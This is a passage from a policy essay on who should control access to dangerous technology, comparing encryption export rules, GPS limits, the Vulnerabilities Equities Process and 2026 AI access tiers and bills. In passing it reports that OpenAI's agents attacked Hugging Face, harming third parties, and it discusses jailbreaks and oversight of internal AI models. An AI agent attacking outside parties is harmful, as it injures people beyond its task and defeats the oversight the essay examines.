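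Farrell (2013), in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, reproduces an essay he wrote with Martha Finnemore after Edward Snowden leaked the NSA's secrets. They argue that American influence depends partly on other countries seeing the US-led order as legitimate, and that Washington can't always live up to the principles that make the order look legitimate. For example, they write, the United States pressed some countries to give up their nuclear ambitions while tacitly accepting Israel's weapons. Allies used to ignore the gap because they benefited from the order. Leaked documents make this harder, because a government looks weak if it says nothing when everyone knows it has seen the proof.

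Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, an American research institute, disagreed with Farrell and Finnemore in an exchange reprinted in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014). He quoted Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, who said that governments deal with the United States "because it's in their interest". Cohen predicted that Germany wouldn't leave NATO over the NSA's tapping of its chancellor's phone. Farrell and Finnemore replied that voters could force reluctant leaders to react. Brazil's president had curtailed relations with the United States after reports that the NSA spied on the state oil company.

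Both sides were partly right. Germany stayed in NATO, and most governments went back to working with Washington. But in 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies, in a case that began with Snowden's disclosures. The United States seems to have lost specific favours because of its hypocrisy but kept its alliances.

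Farrell and Finnemore don't want hypocrisy to disappear. Their later essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, describes it as a middle course between abandoning a country's ideals and refusing to deal with any government that falls short of them.

An institution's hypocrisy in restricting a technology it uses doesn't show that outsiders should have the technology, because the restriction may still be right. A doctor who smokes is correct that smoking causes cancer, and patients harm themselves if they ignore the warning because the doctor smokes. Similarly, a nuclear-armed government can be right that one more nuclear power would make the world more dangerous.

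Hypocrisy still matters as evidence of whether an institution believes its own warnings. If a company says a model is too dangerous to sell but lets its own staff run it carelessly, outsiders may reasonably doubt its sincerity. California alleges that OpenAI left safeguards off its internal models, which would raise that doubt if true. Hypocrisy also weakens a gatekeeper's right to punish others for doing what it does itself.

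Deception is worse than hypocrisy. The 2014 exchange mentions Snowden's revelation that the NSA had secretly weakened encryption standards it claimed to be improving. People who used those standards relied on the agency's advice, as Raz thinks people should when an authority is legitimate, and the agency exploited their trust.

### Five questions to ask of a restriction

These arguments suggest five questions. Does the restriction benefit the people it excludes, judged by their own interests? Are the rules and the reasons for them public? Do rules made by someone else limit the gatekeeper's own use? Have the excluded people or their representatives agreed to the restriction? Does it loosen as the danger declines?

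The last question draws on the principle of proportionate access, which Toh and Jain propose for AI. They argue that access should be narrower for more capable, autonomous and dangerous systems, and should depend on how safe a system has proved. They add that fear of the strongest systems does not justify restricting harmless ones. A company that applied the principle consistently would also limit what its own staff could do with an untested model.

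| | Encryption export rules, 1990s | Satellite images of the Iran war, 2026 | AI companies' tiers, 2026 | US limits on AI models, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to those shut out | Little for foreign buyers; some for Americans, through better intelligence | Some, from hiding recent pictures of allied troops | Probably, while defenders repair flaws | Doubtful; the directive also stopped defenders |
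| Public rules and reasons | Rules public, much of the evidence secret | No published terms | Conditions mostly public, but companies can still refuse | No public text for the directive; a request for GPT-5.6 |
| Outside limits on the gatekeeper's own use | Wiretap law at home, few limits abroad | Oversight by Congress, mostly secret | Few; state laws mainly require disclosure | Courts and Congress, to a degree |
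| Agreement | Americans through Congress, foreigners not at all | None from the press or public | Customers by contract | Voters indirectly, foreign users not at all |
| Shrinks with the danger | Slowly, under pressure | After months, and incompletely | More users over time, but no end date | Yes, within three weeks |

The answers can't be added up into a score, because the questions serve different purposes. If a restriction neither benefits the people it excludes nor protects anyone else from serious harm, better procedures can't justify it. Where there is a real danger, the answers to the other questions determine how far people should trust the gatekeeper to handle it.

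The encryption controls had a firmer legal basis than the satellite hold, which rested on a request, but they had little legitimate authority over the foreigners they affected most. Government limits on AI can seem more legitimate than companies' access tiers because officials answer to courts and voters, but that advantage shrinks when officials make a request instead of publishing an order.

### Who should have decided about Mythos?

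Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one filter that, unlike the others, was invisible to users. The Stimson Center describes it as a defence against distillation, while Ball describes it as weakening the model's help with AI research. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible on 11 June.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software firm Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company behind the decision was more at fault for having "assumed the decision was theirs to make" than for the decision itself. He accepts that its leaders are thoughtful people facing hard problems, but writes that good intentions are "not a governance system". He wants a well-funded public research effort so that scientists can work on the strongest models without joining a private company.

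Other critics make the same complaint about Anthropic's limits on military use. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, in Tech Policy Press, agrees with those limits and calls the Pentagon's retaliation an abuse of power, but argues that elected representatives should set such limits, however wise the company is. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, points out that the document Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour gives the company's own instructions the highest priority. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, also in Tech Policy Press, objects that Project Glasswing included large companies but left out the people who assess AI's risks for the public.

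Still, someone had to decide who would get access to the model, and in April 2026 no public body was ready to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that no regulator could have ordered Anthropic to withhold the model or prevented a general release. The EU could not yet enforce its rules for such models, and those rules didn't specify how much a company had to reduce the risks. California's and New York's laws gave officials no power to stop a release. Anthropic couldn't avoid the decision by keeping the model from everyone, because that would also have affected who could defend themselves.

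In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejects "centrally" deciding "who gets to defend themselves" and promises clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. Axios described this in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Published criteria bring a company closer to the rule of law, but OpenAI chose the criteria itself, as Anthropic did.

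Ball makes a useful distinction between technical questions and questions of fairness. Politicians lack the expertise and time to judge how serious a jailbreak is. But voters and their representatives can decide, without running a test, whether it is fair for a company to secretly weaken a paying customer's answers. On this view, Konwinski's complaint is strongest about the hidden filter and weaker about holding back Mythos for a few weeks while software makers repaired their products.

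A volunteer who directs traffic after a crash has no official authority, but drivers are still right to obey because they will get through more safely. The volunteer's authority ends when a police officer arrives, and the volunteer shouldn't decide whether to call the police. Anthropic still runs the successor to Glasswing, months after suggesting that an independent body might be better. Congress hadn't given any regulator the job by early December, so the company can fairly say that nobody has come to take over. It has less of an excuse for not making changes that need no new law, such as letting someone outside the company hear appeals from the people it turns down.

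## What has limited or ended such restrictions?

Institutions have usually relaxed or dropped a restriction when other suppliers, lost sales, workarounds, judges or their own changed needs made it less useful or harder to keep. The table gives a leading example of each of these causes. Institutions have rarely dropped a restriction because critics convinced them that it was illegitimate.

| What weakened the restriction | Example | How long it took | What stayed restricted |
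|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers | US limit on satellite images of Israel | About 8 years after foreign companies began selling sharper ones | American images sharper than 0.4 metres |
| Commercial losses | US controls on encryption exports | About 8 years from the 40-bit deal to the rules of 2000 | Many sales to foreign governments, and equipment for communications networks |
| Workarounds | Corrections to the civilian GPS signal | About 6 years until the Coast Guard broadcast its own | Accuracy for anyone without a second receiver or out of range |
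| Court challenges | The Pentagon's bans on Anthropic | About 4 weeks to a first ruling | The Pentagon's label under its other law |
| The gatekeeper's own interest | Degraded civilian GPS signal | 10 years | The military's encrypted signal |

Foreign competition weakens restrictions slowly because a rival first has to build an equal product, and the restricting institution then has to acknowledge it. According to Diffie and Landau, the United States accounted for a little more than half of the world's economy just after the Second World War, so a buyer it turned away often had nowhere else to go. It also coordinated its controls with Japan, Australia, New Zealand and most of Western Europe through a committee called COCOM. Both advantages shrank as other countries' industries grew. A buyer needs only one willing supplier, and in the 1990s, although France restricted encryption even at home,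 Denmark had no controls on it.

Lost sales gave American software companies a reason to lobby, but the bills they backed in Congress never had nearly enough votes to override the veto the president had promised. The administration still gave in once a bill was heading for the House floor. That gave the companies the sales they most wanted, which probably explains why nobody fought as hard over the remaining controls. In 2026, lost sales did little to help people who wanted pictures of the Iran war, because the satellite companies' biggest customer was the government that had asked them to withhold the images.

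People with the right skills can work around some restrictions quickly. Pretty Good Privacy reached foreign users soon after its release in 1991, and Diffie and Landau report that few people who published open-source encryption complied with the licensing rules. But a workaround requires some access to the restricted technology. Anyone at a surveyed spot could measure the GPS error and cancel it, while nobody can correct a satellite picture that the company never released. The nearest equivalent to these workarounds in AI is a jailbreak, which a company can block for everyone at once because the model runs on its own computers.

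Judges acted quickly for Anthropic, but Daniel Bernstein spent about five years on his encryption case without getting a binding appeals court ruling. Courts also need an order to review, and requests like those about Planet's images and GPT-5.6 aren't orders.

Restrictions ended most completely when the institution that imposed them wanted the change, as the Pentagon did with GPS once it had another way to deny the signal to an enemy. Clinton's advisers were also thinking about Galileo, a foreign supplier that didn't exist yet, and it had some influence on the decision.

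In all five cases, outsiders got more access, but the gatekeeper's own use continued much as before. The United States kept its spy satellites, the NSA its codebreakers, and the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI suppliers. Competition and lawsuits can reduce the inequality without limiting what the gatekeeper does with its better version.

### Foreign-availability tests

Under the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods, foreign availability can be a legal reason to lift an export control. The product must come from a source outside the United States, the country in question must be able to get it, its quality must be comparable, and there must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. An exporter can submit evidence, or the department can investigate on its own. If the product meets these conditions, the department should normally drop the licence requirement,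 but the president can keep it on national security grounds while diplomats try to persuade the foreign supplier to stop selling.

In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher let American companies sell common desktop computers to the Soviet bloc after finding that buyers there could get similar machines elsewhere. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected. The disagreement was predictable because Commerce represents exporters, Defense plans for war, and both could reasonably claim to know which machines were comparable.

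Quality is even harder to compare for AI models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on a long simulated attack than on short hacking tasks, so an official who chose the short tasks would lift a control sooner. The test also has to be run on time, which NOAA failed to do with its limit on images of Israel.

A foreign-availability test can't help customers while the gatekeeper has no foreign equal, which is when its power over them is greatest. Suppose a company releases a stronger model every four months and foreign rivals match each one after seven. Every model would eventually pass the test and become available to everyone. But the company would always have at least one newer model, and usually two, that no foreign rival had matched, so its best model would always stay restricted.

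The test also measures only whether a restriction is futile, so a harmful restriction stays in place if nobody else sells the product. A useful one may end because a single careless supplier sells it. The test does not apply to the gatekeeper's own use.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding how it uses one dangerous kind of knowledge, that of software flaws. When an agency finds an unknown flaw in Windows, for instance, officials choose whether to tell Microsoft, which will repair it for everyone, or to keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. "Equities" is Washington jargon for the interests that each agency has at stake.

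In 2010 the U.S. government adopted a secret procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it knew about. In April 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for years about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web. The agency denied this, and President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, published a list of questions that officials consider before keeping a flaw secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then sued for the document describing the procedure and obtained a censored copy. In November 2017 the Trump administration published a charter containing most of the rules.

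Under the charter, ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, Defense, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA and the FBI take part through their parent departments. A White House official chairs the board, but the NSA, which has a strong interest in secrecy, runs its secretariat.

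An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The secretariat has one working day to notify the other agencies, which then have five to agree or object. If any object, the agencies have seven working days to look for a consensus. The board settles the remaining disputes, by majority vote if necessary, and an outvoted agency can appeal to the National Security Council. The government aims to tell the software's maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose a flaw, and the board annually reconsiders each decision to keep one.

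The charter groups its criteria under four headings:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product, how much damage could an attacker do, how likely is an adversary to learn of the flaw, and would users install a repair?
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations.** How valuable is the flaw, and are there other ways to get the same result?
- **Commerce.** How would American companies react if they learned that the government had known?
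- **Foreign relations.** How would other countries react?

The board can also compromise. It can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, or warn allied governments in secret.

The largest exception covers flaws subject to agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations. An agency reports these directly to the chair, and the other members learn only how many there are. The details of the exception are classified. Such agreements can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016, the FBI paid outsiders to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the tool without the technical details. Apple never got the information from the FBI. An agency that wants to avoid a review therefore has a reason to buy tools without those details.

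Outsiders can check very little of this. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. A law passed in December 2019 requires annual reports to the congressional intelligence committees, with an unclassified part. The first public figures, released in 2025, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had kept after a review in an earlier year. Those ten are evidence that repeat reviews sometimes change the outcome. But the government didn't publish how many flaws it kept, so the 39 could be 91 percent of those it considered that year, or 10 percent.

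The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, a tool the NSA built to exploit a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA used it for more than five years and obtained extraordinary intelligence with it, but that some staff found it so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw. According to the Post, the agency told Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

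On 12 May, 59 days after the patch came out, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of the hospital organisations in England's National Health Service. In June the NotPetya attack used the same tool, along with stolen passwords, and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion.

In the NSA's defense, a patch was available before both attacks, and the victims hadn't installed it. But if the patch had come out five years earlier, users would have had far more time to install it, and many would have replaced their old computers before the attacks. It isn't public whether the flaw ever went through the interagency review, so officials may have bypassed the procedure, or followed it and misjudged the risk of theft.

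The case for secrecy also depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws within a year, while a Harvard study of a different set of flaws estimated 15 to 20 percent. Over five years, an annual rate of 5.7 percent gives a 25 percent chance of rediscovery, and a rate of 17 percent gives 61 percent. Both estimates predate models like Mythos, and the case for keeping a flaw secret is weaker if anyone with a similar model can find it.

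The procedure has had some force. In January 2020, the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, a flaw that would have been valuable to a spy agency. But the charter is executive policy. Software users can't go to court if officials ignore it, a president can change it, and a 2017 bill that would have written the procedure into law didn't pass. The procedure's most useful feature is that departments with little use for a hacking tool, such as Commerce and Energy, get a vote on whether others may keep it.

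### Amodei's proposals for AI legislation

AI companies have nothing like this board. As of early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump the same month. The White House's task force on superintelligence has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

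Companies have also proposed rules. In June, Amodei recommended technical testing of frontier models, similar to that for aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier. Anthropic's plan would let the government stop or reverse a release, while OpenAI's wouldn't let the evaluator block a model. Both plans dealt mainly with what customers get.

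By November, Amodei had extended his plan to cover the companies' own use of their models. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about his essay, companies would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could stop training runs as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train and notes that the government could act even if a danger wasn't imminent.

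Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to examine it first. His own company is experimenting with a 14-day wait, which he may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the difference to commercial pressure.

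This rule would be the reverse of an ordinary access tier. The public might be using a model for any purpose while the company's own researchers could use it for everything except making better models. The rule would need to cover competitors too, or a rival could buy access on the first day and use the model in its own research.

In a hypothetical case where a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one does, a company whose researchers wait 90 days to use it loses about 18 days of progress. If the new model doubles their speed, the company loses 90 days. So the rule would slow a company only a little while each model is a modest improvement, but much more when research is speeding up sharply, which is the situation Amodei worries about. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help doesn't show which case applies, because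 it measures the effect of AI as a whole rather than the gain from each new model.

Regulators would also have to define what counts as a new model. Kwon and Casper explain that companies can adjust an internal system continuously because no customers expect stable versions of it. A company could avoid a 90-day wait by making twenty small improvements, none of which counts as a new model. A threshold based on measured ability would be harder to evade than one based on version names, but someone outside the company would have to do the measuring.

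### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An older federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was meant to prevent a loss of human control, but Kwon and Casper found that its wording let officials enforce it only against models released to outsiders.

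| Proposal | Would it limit the company's own use? | Main power over models | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Yes, from the start of training | Stopping training runs and releases | An essay, without the text of a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, with tests before internal use | Safety standards, emergency halts | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |
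| MONITOR Act | Mainly limits release | Approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Unclear; no binding federal safety standards | Blocking dangerous models | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No enforcement until release | Demanding code, data and weights | Not law |

The SAFE AI Act would regulate the companies' own work most closely. Government evaluators inside the companies would test a model before staff or customers used it. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when a model harmed third parties in ways the developer didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging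 Face. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also includes civil penalties and a promise of due process.

The MONITOR Act would write into law a process similar to the one officials used informally with GPT-5.6. A company refused permission to release a model could then challenge the decision, but the model could still do months of work inside the company before anyone applied to release it. Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that truly independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising ideas.

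MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verification organisations instead of government testers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends this choice by arguing that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough, so the science has to develop quickly and needs private money and talent. But as in financial auditing, a verifier that depends on the companies for business has a reason to go easy on them, unless the government assigns the work or punishes careless verifiers.

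### Criteria, deadlines, appeals and research access

Smaller reforms would give people who are denied access more protection without deciding who should have the strongest models. Published selection criteria help applicants and make favouritism easier to spot, but someone still has to interpret them. For example, the American encryption rules of 2000 treated businesses and governments differently, and companies then argued with officials for years about how to classify customers such as partly state-owned telephone companies.

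Deadlines stop a gatekeeper from blocking a request by never answering it. Under the same encryption rules, a company that heard nothing within thirty days could ship its product. But officials could demand more time if they thought the review wasn't going properly, and Diffie and Landau warned that such vague grounds invited unequal treatment. Restrictions themselves can have deadlines too. For example, a company might have to open a hacking model to all qualified defenders after six months unless an outside body agreed to an extension. No fixed date would be safe for some restrictions, such as those on help with making a pathogen.

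An appeal needs to be decided by someone who didn't make the original decision. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, to avoid what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions, yet organisations that Anthropic refuses access to Mythos can only apply to Anthropic again. Losing that access is usually less serious than losing the right to train a model, so the process for it can be simpler, but both processes need an independent judge.

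None of these reforms limits what the gatekeeper does with its own copy. Access for independent researchers comes closer, because it limits the gatekeeper's control over the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed public rewards for finding safety flaws and a legal safe harbour for people who study AI systems. The proposal deals with systems that companies have already deployed, so a safe harbour alone wouldn't give anyone access to internal models. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A law guaranteeing access to internal models and the right to publish would remove much of that dependence.

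### Capture and the cost of delay

Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's advocacy for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Stigler's theory predicts that a successful industry will seek rules that keep newcomers out, and frontier testing would cost a small developer proportionally more than Anthropic. Making every company wait 90 days before using a new model would also protect the leading company, since a rival that suddenly built a better model couldn't immediately use it to pull ahead.

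The details of the plan answer part of this charge. Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company seeking protection would be expected to want a single weak national law and immunity for anyone who complied with it. The plan has also become less convenient for Anthropic since June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that Congress could override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong.

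Legislators can also ease restrictions on newcomers. The original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but the revised bill lets states have stronger ones. Companies may find it expensive to follow several sets of rules, but a weak national standard that overrode state law would remove a protection that voters in California and New York already have.

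In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects less to the rules than to who is writing them. He agrees that competition for profit can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. His objection is a good reason for Congress to rewrite the plan, but not to leave the companies unregulated, because the companies would then still set the pace.

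Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A regulator that takes three months to review each model holds up repairs, medicines and products, and the people affected rarely know it. Supporters of a waiting period can reply that it applies only to building the next model, so it needn't delay customers. Testing before release does delay them, so the case for it depends on how much harm the tests prevent, which nobody can measure well yet.

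Another worry is that China won't wait. Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China by other means, particularly export controls on advanced chips, and that it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Losing a few weeks of progress would leave most of the average lead over Chinese models intact. But if the lead is as short as some experts believe, several precautions together could erase it.

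Critics who want stronger rules object to a different delay, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the recent pace, about eleven models would hold the top spot in turn during that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but until the rest of the law applied, officials would have to decide on those orders without the evaluators and standards meant to inform their decisions.

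The proposals are also aimed at companies, but the government is a gatekeeper too. If a regulator blocked a model as too dangerous, the NSA might still want a copy to break into foreign networks. That decision would resemble deciding whether to disclose a secret software flaw, and an agency that wanted the model shouldn't be the only one making it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers a starting point for that review, if lawmakers write it into statute and narrow the exceptions that have let agencies avoid it.
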